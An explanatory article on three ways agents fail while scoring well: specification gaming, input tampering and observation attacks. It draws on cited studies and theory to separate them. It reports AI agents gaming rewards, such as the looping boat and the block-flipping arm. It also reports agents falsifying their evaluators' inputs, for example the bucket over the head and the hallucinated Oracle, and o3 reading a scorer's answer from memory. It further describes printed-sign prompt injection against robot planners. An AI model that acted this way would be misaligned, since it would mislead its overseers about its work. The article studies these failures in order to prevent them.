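# Specification gaming, input tampering and adversarial observations: how to tell them apart and what to do about each

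## What are the three kinds of failure?

Specification gaming, input tampering and observation attacks are three ways in which an artificial agent can fail at its task while its score or its sensors indicate success. In specification gaming, the agent earns a high score because its designers wrote a flawed objective. In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information used to calculate its score. In an observation attack, an outsider falsifies what the agent sees. Researchers have often put two or more of these under one name, but the fixes have little in common. Correcting a flawed objective, for example, does not stop an outsider from falsifying the agent's observations.

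### The agent and its reward

Most research on these failures comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, illustrates the method with a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal and negative reward for breaking the mug.

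Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot want it to put every parcel on a shelf in the aisle printed on the parcel's label. They can't watch the robot all day, so they mount a camera above the shelves and write a scoring rule that gives the robot one point each time the camera records it placing a parcel on a shelf.

The robot is the *agent*. The *state* is the condition of the warehouse at a given moment, including where the robot and each parcel are and what is written on the signs over the aisles. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, such as turning, lifting or setting down, and it changes the state. The robot's sensors give it an *observation*, which is a partial and sometimes mistaken picture of the state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. The points are its *reward*.

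The usual mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) define it as a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function *R* that assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a starting state. In a standard MDP, the agent observes the full state. The warehouse is a *partially observable* MDP, in which some of the state is hidden from the agent.

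Nothing in this model guarantees that *R* measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues therefore gave each of their test environments, which are small grids like a chessboard, a second function *R\** that scores the behaviour the designers want, and they hid it from the agent. In the warehouse, *R* counts placements on camera, while *R\** would count parcels in their proper aisles. The robot's *observed reward* is the points it actually receives. Its *true reward* is what it would receive if the score measured the intended task correctly. The *reward process* is everything between the warehouse floor and the robot's tally of points: the camera, the scoring rule, any human feedback and the channel that carries the result.

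### Three ways to lose a parcel

Suppose the robot lifts a parcel off its shelf and puts it back a hundred times while the other parcels sit on the loading dock. The camera records every placement correctly, and the rule awards a hundred points. This is specification gaming, because the designers wanted the parcels shelved but wrote a rule that rewards placements, and the robot's policy exploits the difference.

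Specification gaming has occurred in real experiments. In 2016 researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead.

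Now suppose the robot places a screen in front of the camera and plays a recording of parcels going onto shelves, so that the scoring rule receives pictures of events that are not happening. A rule that rewarded each parcel only once would end the lifting and replacing, but it would not help here as long as the recording showed a different parcel each time. This is tampering because the robot has interfered with its own reward process, and it is *input* tampering because the robot did so by falsifying what the rule receives about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function itself, as when an agent rewrites the program that counts the points or corrupts the feedback that trains that program.

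Leike and colleagues built a small grid environment to demonstrate input tampering. Their agent waters tomato plants, which dry out at random, and earns reward for the number of plants that *look* watered. If the agent steps onto the cell containing a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts language models into a text version of the same garden. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini collected an average observed reward of 13.26 against a hidden score of 3.41. The prompts left out both the objective and the reward structure, so the gap is weak evidence of intent to deceive, but it does show that the observed reward stopped tracking the task it should measure.

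In the last case, an observation attack, the robot does nothing odd. It finds its way by the aisle signs, which it learned to do from recordings of human workers. One night a stranger swaps two of the signs. The robot still carries each parcel to the aisle whose sign matches the label, so parcels for those two aisles end up in the wrong place.

The objective is also flawed, since the rule gives points for a parcel on any shelf, but that flaw did not cause the robot to misplace the parcels. A rule that checked the aisle would have withheld the points and perhaps alerted a manager, but a robot with a fixed policy would have kept following the signs. A robot that drops everything on the nearest shelf because any shelf earns points would be gaming the specification. The misplaced parcels might look the same the next morning, but every sign would be in its right place.

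Experiments with real signs make the stranger plausible. In *CHAI* (2025), researchers wrote printed messages that misled the vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) steering simulated drones and vehicles, with success rates of up to 93 percent, and confirmed the effect on a physical robotic vehicle. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a case closer to the warehouse, in which labels such as "Default fruit basket" can lead a sorting robot to put items in the wrong place. Training a robot to ignore signs would be a poor answer, because some signs carry warnings it should heed. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm that refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", but the same unprotected system also packed a toy despite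 a handwritten warning that its paint was wet.

### What separates them

To classify a failure, an investigator needs to know whether the scoring rule's inputs were accurate. If any signal was false, the investigator also needs to know who made it false and whether it was used to compute the reward or to choose an action.

| Failure | Inputs to the scoring rule | Source of the false signal | What the false signal feeds |
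|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Accurate | None | Nothing |
| Input tampering | False | The agent | The reward |
| Observation attack | Accurate, if the rule has its own sensor | An outsider | The choice of action |

The proviso about the sensor matters because the reward and the agent's observation don't always come from separate sensors. In the warehouse, the scoring rule uses a camera above the shelves and the robot steers by its own sensors, so a stranger can corrupt one without affecting the other. In the tomato garden, the reward is computed from the agent's own observation, so the bucket corrupts both.

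It can also be hard to tell whether the agent or its environment is responsible for a corrupted input. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The water causes the short circuit, but the robot chooses to stand in it, so whether this counts as tampering depends on how one defines the agent's influence over its inputs. The formal definitions are meant to settle such cases.

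Leike and colleagues instead call a problem one of *specification* if *R* and *R\** differ, and one of *robustness* if the two are identical but the agent finds it hard to score well, for instance because an adversary is working against it. Their boat race and tomato garden are both specification problems. The distinction matters to a designer because more or better training on the reward can help if the fault lowers the reward, but can make a bad policy more efficient if it doesn't.

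### Training and deployment

During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy in response to reward. Once the robot is deployed, its owners may freeze the policy, and reward then no longer changes its behaviour, even if someone still records it. Other systems keep learning after deployment. Everitt and colleagues model the second case, which they call online learning, because tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward.

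An outsider can interfere during training or after it, with different results. Suppose that during training a stranger hangs a photograph of busy shelves in front of the scoring camera whenever the robot stands idle, so the scoring rule counts the idle time as work. The robot earns points for idling and learns to idle. This is reward poisoning, in which an outsider falsifies the reward or feedback from which the agent learns. If the stranger hangs the photograph after the owners have frozen the policy, the monthly figures will be wrong, but the robot's behavior won't change.

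Swapped signs, by contrast, mislead a frozen policy at once, because the policy depends on fresh observations at every step. During training they can do slower damage, because a robot that is still learning the layout may keep going to the wrong aisle after someone has put the signs back.

Bad habits that an agent learns in training can also persist after deployment. A robot that learned to lift parcels and put them back for points may keep doing it in a warehouse where nobody awards points. Much of the confusion over terms comes from this case.

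### One name, several failures

"Reward hacking" began as a broad term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applied it both to a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes, and to one that is rewarded for cleaning and makes messes to clean. By the tests above, closing the eyes is input tampering and making messes is gaming. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) kept the broad term but divided it into "reward gaming" and "reward tampering", because gaming calls for a more accurate model of the reward, while tampering may instead call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

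Researchers did not settle on that division. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they list avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in solving it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) likewise presents reward tampering as a more troubling form of specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues (2021), three of whom also co-wrote the Krakovna post, use "gaming" more narrowly than "specification gaming". They say that reward tampering "excludes" the gaming of a reward function, but within a few lines they use "specification gaming" to cover unintended reward of any origin.

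Other works are harder to reconcile. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, but also lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. Dharna and colleagues also equate the two terms, but they distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints and concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

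"Wireheading" alludes to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. Researchers use the word in different senses. Everitt and colleagues use it for interference with the reward program or its output. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for manipulation of the measurement process, and they place it specifically in the observation channel. In their experiment, a language model graded its own summaries and received the grade as its reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05.

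The term "reward hacking" is also used for cases where the model receives no reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In its tests, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, but instead searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed. METR follows common practice in calling this reward hacking, but notes that the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests. METR's explanation is that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. That is plausible, but the tests cannot establish it because they show only how the model behaves, not how it was trained.

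NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for training and "cheating" for evaluations, and it judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) prefer "deployment-time specification gaming" in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Rogero (2026) uses "reward hacking" more broadly in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, applying it to an image classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia but relied on signs of which hospital had taken the scan. The classifier learned from labelled examples and never received a reward.

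These differences affect how to read the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments, classes two studies as reward hacking but warns that they measure "related but distinct phenomena". One study examines specification gaming by reasoning models, and the other examines models that rewrote their own reward functions. A remedy that worked in one study might not apply to the other.

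From here on, *specification gaming* is used in the narrow sense of scoring well on a flawed objective without doing the intended task, while the inputs to the scoring rule stay accurate. *Tampering* is interference by the agent with the reward process, and *input tampering* is the kind that falsifies the information the scoring rule receives about the world. This usage is close to that of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which distinguishes exploiting misspecified objectives from directly manipulating the reward channel. The terms "reward hacking" and "wireheading" appear only in descriptions of other people's work. When a model cheats on a test that gives it no reward, the test score is treated as the reward, and the same distinctions apply.

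## When does the fault lie in the objective itself?

The boat that circled in the lagoon had a faulty objective. Its sensors worked, the game correctly registered each target it hit, and the agent earned every point under the game's rules. But CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the original account of the experiment. The researchers had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing agents on the assumption that a high score would go with finishing the race.

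A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. As an invented example, suppose a full race passes thirty targets worth one point each. A boat that finishes earns thirty points, and the game ends. A boat that circles in the lagoon earns three points per circle, so it is ahead after eleven circles and can keep scoring.

Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) treat the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*, meaning that the designer assigns a number to each state and rewards the agent at every step by the change in that number. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that returns to its starting state gains nothing from such a reward. A warehouse rule that gives a point when a parcel goes onto a shelf and takes one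 away when it comes off works the same way. Removing and replacing a parcel a hundred times would add up to zero, although the rule would still reward putting parcels in the wrong aisle.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere on the course or if there had been no lagoon. The same scoring rule can therefore be harmless in one environment and useless in another, so a definition of a faulty objective has to take the environment into account.

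### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave such a definition. It compares policies by their *expected return*, *J*(π), which is the total reward that a policy π earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

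*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A switch that leaves either return unchanged does not violate this condition.

Three robots each follow a different policy for one shift in the warehouse. The idle robot does nothing. The sorting robot carries forty parcels to their proper aisles. The repeating robot puts the same parcel on its proper shelf a hundred times.

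| Policy | Observed return (placements on camera) | True return (parcels in their proper aisles) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting | 40 | 40 |
| Repeating | 100 | 1 |

Switching from idling to sorting raises both returns. Switching from sorting to repeating raises the observed return by 60 but lowers the true return by 39, so the two rewards are hackable relative to these three policies. If the owners fit latches that hold each parcel on its shelf, repeating is no longer possible, and the same two rewards are unhackable relative to the remaining two policies.

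The two rewards are also unhackable on a set that contains only idling and repeating, even though a manager would want neither. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that knowing two rewards are hackable does not tell us whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

It is hard to guess which simplifications of a reward are safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth one point, a reward that ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that ignores both the bedroom and the kitchen is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the true values are instead 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of one point per room is still unhackable. But if the kitchen's true value is 3, that reward becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic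 and bedroom scores more than cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3).

### Why unhackable pairs are rare

A pair of reward functions is trivially unhackable if both rank all policies the same way, or if one gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable.

When the set of policies is finite, some rules miss differences between policies but never rank two policies the wrong way round. For example, a coarse rule could pay one point per shift if at least one parcel is in its proper aisle. Idling earns 0, while sorting and repeating both earn 1, so the rule fails to distinguish sorting from repeating but reverses no comparison. To prove that such rules exist in general, Skalse and colleagues start from one reward function and change it gradually until it reverses one of its comparisons. The two policies must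 tie before their order reverses.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem also requires that the policies' *visit counts* do not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits usually counting for less. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so it cannot tie some policies without tying all of them. Sets of policies that fail this condition are unusual, and the broader result still holds.

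The coarse rule stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin before each shift and either sorts or idles all night. Its expected return is 0.5 under the coarse rule and 20 under the true reward. Switching to repeating raises the coarse return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1.

The general argument works the same way. Mixing the best policy with the worst in varying proportions moves both expected returns smoothly from their lowest values to their highest. Any other policy therefore has the same first return as some mixture and the same second return as some mixture, possibly a different one. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one return and lower on the other, so the rewards are hackable. The rewards are unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture on both returns, in which case the two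 rewards rank all policies identically.

This argument needs a robot that remembers the coin toss all night. A robot that tosses a fresh coin at each step wanders back and forth in the hallway instead of walking to one end. For robots that choose only by the current state, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that expected return is a sum of visit counts weighted by the rewards. If a set of policies contains an *open* subset, meaning one in which the policies can vary a little in every direction, two such sums agree on every comparison only if they increase in the same direction. Such a set therefore has no unhackable pairs of reward functions beyond the trivial ones. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness, does not help, because both of those sets still contain an open subset.

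### Is the definition too strict?

Almost every imperfect reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so the definition is not much use for choosing between rewards. They call it "arguably too strict". It can label a reward hackable because some behaviour scores badly but does great good, even if training is unlikely to come across that behaviour. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change on the way. The definition also treats a tiny disagreement between the proxy and true rewards the same as a disastrous one, so they suggest ignoring differences in true return below some threshold. Even when a reward is hackable, training may not find the bad policy.

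They still conclude that designers should restrict the available policies or limit how hard the agent optimises. One way to limit optimisation is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) goes further and calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Its own definition starts from how designers choose a reward, which is to picture ordinary behaviour and look for something measurable that goes along with success. In a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes because the two go together under normal driving. The paper therefore requires the observed reward to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some *base policy* visits. Hacking occurs when an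 agent that optimises the observed reward gets a lower true return than the base policy.

This better fits how people talk about the boat race, and it excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The drawback is that whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the base policy. The repeating robot is hacking when compared with the sorting robot, but not when compared with a robot that shelves one parcel a night.

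Neither definition depends on why the two rewards differ. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of hacking, so a proof that two rewards are hackable cannot show whether the scoring rule received accurate inputs. Someone has to check the inputs separately.

### Faulty rules and environmental loopholes

Even with accurate inputs, the fault can lie in the rule or in the environment. A rule may reward the wrong thing, or it may reward the right thing in an environment with a loophole. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases this way because designers usually fix the first kind by rewriting the rule and the second by changing the environment.

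In a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents stopped finishing off their opponents and instead let the shields recover before attacking again. The rule was faulty because it rewarded damage when the designers wanted victory.

In other early experiments, the researchers left out such intermediate rewards, and the agents learned to run outside the area where the benchmark controlled them. The game then handed their units to its built-in computer player, which was fairly competent. The reward went up, but the learning agents were no longer doing the fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the case as faulty rewards if they had instead penalised the agents for handing over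 control.

Whether a failure is labeled a fault in the objective can depend on which fix someone chose. In a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers changed the environment by enclosing the plain, and they changed the reward by adding a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues explain that the boundary between the two kinds of fault is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. The same ambiguity will arise with coding agents that can edit the tests that score them.

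In 2024, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for screens it had not seen before, to encourage it to explore. It left the first room but then stayed in one corner of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. The behaviour depended on the combination of a reward for novelty, an animated scene and an agent that observed raw pixels. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on.

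When an agent trains in a simulation, the fault can lie in the simulation instead of the objective. In a 2018 experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, which would not have worked in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this fault formally by keeping the reward fixed and comparing two models of how actions change the world. The models are *exploitable* if a policy π ranks above another policy π′ under one model and below it under the other.

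The paper proves that a wrong reward can reproduce any reversal in the ranking of two policies caused by a wrong model of the world, but that a wrong model cannot reproduce every reversal caused by a wrong reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for pressing a left button under one reward function and a right button under another. Always pressing left ranks above always pressing right under the first and below it under the second, and no change in what the buttons do could reverse either ranking. This lends some support to treating loopholes as a special kind of reward fault. However, the proof constructs a reward that reverses the ranking of one chosen pair of policies, so it does not show that designers can fix a bad simulator by editing the reward.

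The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan in an imperfect simulator. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most one percentage point. If one policy scores higher in the simulator and another scores higher in the real world, the two margins cannot both exceed about 0.8 points out of a possible 10 when the planning horizon is about ten steps. With a horizon of about a hundred steps, the limit is about 50 points out of 100, so a simulator that predicts each step well can still favour the wrong policy over a long task.

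### Repairing a reward function

OpenAI's post on the boat race suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method along these lines, which keeps the designer's flawed reward and learns a correction to add to it.

Each round of the method first trains a policy on the current reward. It then pairs runs of that policy with runs of a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a policy trained to imitate a few human demonstrations, and asks a judge which run in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction *g* from the answers, and the next round uses the original reward plus *g*.

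Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the training objective favours small, downward ones. Where the original reward already agreed with the judge, the method pushes *g* towards zero. Where it disagreed, the method changes the better run's reward as little as possible and lowers the worse run's. The reasoning is that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high somewhere. In the boat race, such a correction would lower the reward in the lagoon and leave the rest of the course unchanged.

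Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations:

- In traffic control, the flawed reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars blocked an on-ramp to keep the highway fast.
- In pandemic policy, the reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept restrictions high when infections were low.
- In insulin dosing, the reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.
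- The last was a version of the tomato garden in which a sprinkler makes the plants look watered.

Each round used 361 comparisons in the garden and in traffic, 1,521 in insulin dosing and 6,241 in the pandemic. After two corrections, in three of the four simulations the method was ahead of every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the flawed one. In traffic, it tied with learning from scratch. These first results came from three runs per method. With nine runs, the method had a statistically significant lead over every alternative at some point in each simulation except traffic, and no alternative ever had a significant lead over it once the comparisons had begun.

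Learning from scratch could also introduce a new fault. After 1,800 comparisons in the garden, that approach had learned that being on a tomato plant's cell is good, because the better runs had visited more of these cells. The agent then stayed on one plant.

A program, rather than people, produced the judgments from the true reward, with some random error. This is a common way to test such methods, but it assumes a judge whose preferences follow the true reward. Performance in the garden fell when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a comparison the judge would have got right 90 percent of the time came out right only 75 percent of the time. The method also needs a flawed reward that contains some useful information, and it did not reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random one. The reference policy matters less, and even a random one gave similar results. In insulin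 dosing, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse again, so the repair had left some faults that longer training could exploit.

The theoretical guarantee is modest too. If the judge makes no errors and compares every possible pair of runs, the learned policy does at least as well as the reference policy once the learned policy stops changing. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of just two policies, the learned one and the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the method never reaches the best policy. The learned policy beats the reference and the judge agrees with the reward, so nothing triggers the further correction that would lead to the best policy.

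### What the rule has to go on

Feedback can correct a rule only where the judge has better information than the rule used. In the tomato garden, the simulated judge had access to which plants had water. A person who watched only a picture of the garden would have preferred the runs that used the sprinkler, and their feedback would have strengthened the fault it was meant to repair.

The repaired rule also needs good information when it is in use. In the garden, the correction can depend on where the agent goes, so it can subtract points for stepping onto the sprinkler. If the rule received only the number of plants that look watered, no correction would help, because a watered garden and a dry one that the sprinkler makes look watered would produce the same number, and any rule based on that number would reward both equally.

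Designers then have to change what reaches the judge. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched a simulated robot hand through one camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but did not change the question they asked the judges. In a 2024 project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments naming skills its code did not use, and the labels matched the comments. The solution was to give the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

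A third case is input tampering, though it looks at first like a badly written goal. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, far more than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that make nearby monsters look like other characters. Eventually a monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The goal was reasonable, but the agent had changed the evidence the program used to check whether it had been met.

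## What can an agent learn if its reward may be wrong for any reason?

The *NetHack* agent that ate the yellow mould learned from a program that wrongly recorded success, and it had nothing to check the program against. Everitt and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent in this position can do if it knows that its reward may be wrong in some states, but not which states or why. They proved that it can do very little without further assumptions, then looked for assumptions that would help.

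### A model of wrong rewards

Their model, the corrupt-reward MDP or CRMDP, is an ordinary MDP with one extra part. Each state *s* has a true reward *R\**(*s*) between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* *C* takes the state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

*R*(*s*) = *C*(*s*, *R\**(*s*)).

When the house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, *C* returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, *C* returns the true reward unchanged. A state is *corrupt* if its observed reward differs from its true reward.

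The same function describes the boat race, where *C* raises the reward in the lagoon. It also describes wireheading, which in this paper means that an agent hijacks its own reward channel. *C* then gives a high reward in every state the agent can reach by hijacking the channel. Everitt and colleagues meant the model to treat bad scoring rules, faulty sensors and wireheading alike. Its negative results are therefore very general, because a proof that no agent can cope with some pattern of corruption holds whatever caused the corruption. But the model can't help with diagnosis. A badly written rule and a wet sensor can have exactly the same *C*, even though the first needs rewriting and the second needs drying. A CRMDP also doesn't distinguish tampering with inputs from tampering with the reward function, as Everitt and colleagues later did.

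This sort of corruption is harder to deal with than noise. If a sensor reads too high as often as it reads too low, the agent can visit a state many times and average the readings. In a CRMDP, every visit to a corrupt state gives the same wrong reward, as when the shower reads 1 each time. Even an adversary can be easier to handle than a corrupt state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace some reward samples with any values, but those samples are chosen at random. As long as the adversary's share is small, most samples from any state are genuine, so repeated visits help.

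Everitt and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the true reward an agent misses. If the best policy for a house would collect 90 points of true reward in a hundred steps and the robot's policy collects 30, its regret is 60. The robot doesn't know which house it is in, so they consider a class of possible CRMDPs and take the policy's largest regret in any of them, called its *worst-case regret*. The policy can depend on everything the robot has observed so far, but the robot never observes the true reward.

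### Why no policy is safe

Everitt and colleagues proved that if the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each true reward function with its mirror image, in which high and low rewards are swapped, because corruption can make the two look identical to the agent. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results showing that no search method beats the others on every problem.

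1. Take any world in the class. Build a mirror world with the same states and the same effects of actions, but replace each true reward *R\**(*s*) with 1 − *R\**(*s*). A state worth 0.9 is now worth 0.1.
2. Adjust the corruption to match. The mirror world's corruption function first subtracts the true reward from 1, which undoes the flip, and then applies *C*. The agent therefore observes the same reward in every state as it did before.
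3. Because the observations are identical, the policy behaves identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it earns a total of *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror.
4. Let *M* be the highest total that any policy could earn in the first world and *m* the lowest. The highest total in the mirror is then *t* − *m*. The policy's regret is *M* − *G* in the first world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror.
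5. These two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so one of them is at least half of *M* − *m*. But *M* − *m* is the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Starting from the world where that figure is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, where it could bake cakes. If the sensor is right, the robot should stay in the shower. In the mirror world, showering is worth 0 and baking cakes is worth 1. A robot that spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking has a regret of 30 if the sensor is right and 70 in the mirror world. The lowest regret it can guarantee is 50, which it gets by splitting its time evenly.

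With more rooms, the robot's worst-case regret rises above the theorem's lower limit. If the robot can walk straight into any of 25 rooms, there is at least one where it spends at most 1/25 of its time, and that may be the only room with any true reward. Its worst-case regret is then at least 0.96 per step, on a scale where the worst possible policy has a regret of 1.

This is not very surprising, as Everitt and colleagues admit. If any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem is useful in practice because it forces anyone who claims to have a robust agent to state their assumptions about the errors.

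*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that favouring the simplest explanation is not enough to solve a closely related problem, working out what a person wants from what they do. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and plan well, or may hate stairs and plan perversely. The half-of-the-worst regret bound also applies directly to this problem.

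An observer can't identify a person's reward by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language. The explanation that someone hates stairs and plans perversely is about as simple as the explanation that they love stairs and plan sensibly. Some explanations are simpler than either, such as that the person has no preferences and a planner that just produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and can't get them from observation alone.

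For a robot with a faulty sensor, it is more promising to assume that corruption is rare, because the robot can then usually tell a world from its mirror. If nearly every reading is correct in a world, nearly every reading is wrong in its mirror, so the robot can rule out the mirror.

### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the corruption in two ways. Some states may be *safe*, meaning that the designers know they are free of corruption, for instance those in which the robot is back in the laboratory. At most *q* of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. They rejected the alternative assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because it rules out the cases they wanted to study, such as the shower, where the error can be as large as the scale allows.

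Everitt and colleagues then assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there for any length of time, and high rewards are plentiful. In the conference version of the paper, at least half of the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a third have 2/3 or more, and so on.

One agent in this environment maximises the observed reward. Another tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward as evidence of it. This second agent starts with a probability for every CRMDP in the class, updates these probabilities as it explores, and chooses the actions that give the highest expected true reward. If it concluded that the shower reading was probably false, it would leave the shower. One would expect it to do much better than the first agent.

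In the worst case, both agents do equally badly. If there are *n* risky states and two or more may be corrupt, both have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step in some classes of CRMDPs.

Suppose, for example, that ten rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two rooms are corrupt. After visiting them all, the robot calculates that room 10, with its observed reward of 1.0, has the highest expected true reward, so it goes there and stays. But its observations also fit a world in which the true reward is 0.1 in room 10 and 1.0 in room 1. Only those two rooms are corrupt in that world, and high true rewards are as common as high observed ones, because the two rooms have swapped values. In that world, the robot earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, and it can't discover this from anything it observes in room 10.

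With different beliefs, the robot might have gone to room 7, but in some possible world room 7 is the dud. The only exceptions are beliefs so evenly balanced that the robot never rates one room above all the others.

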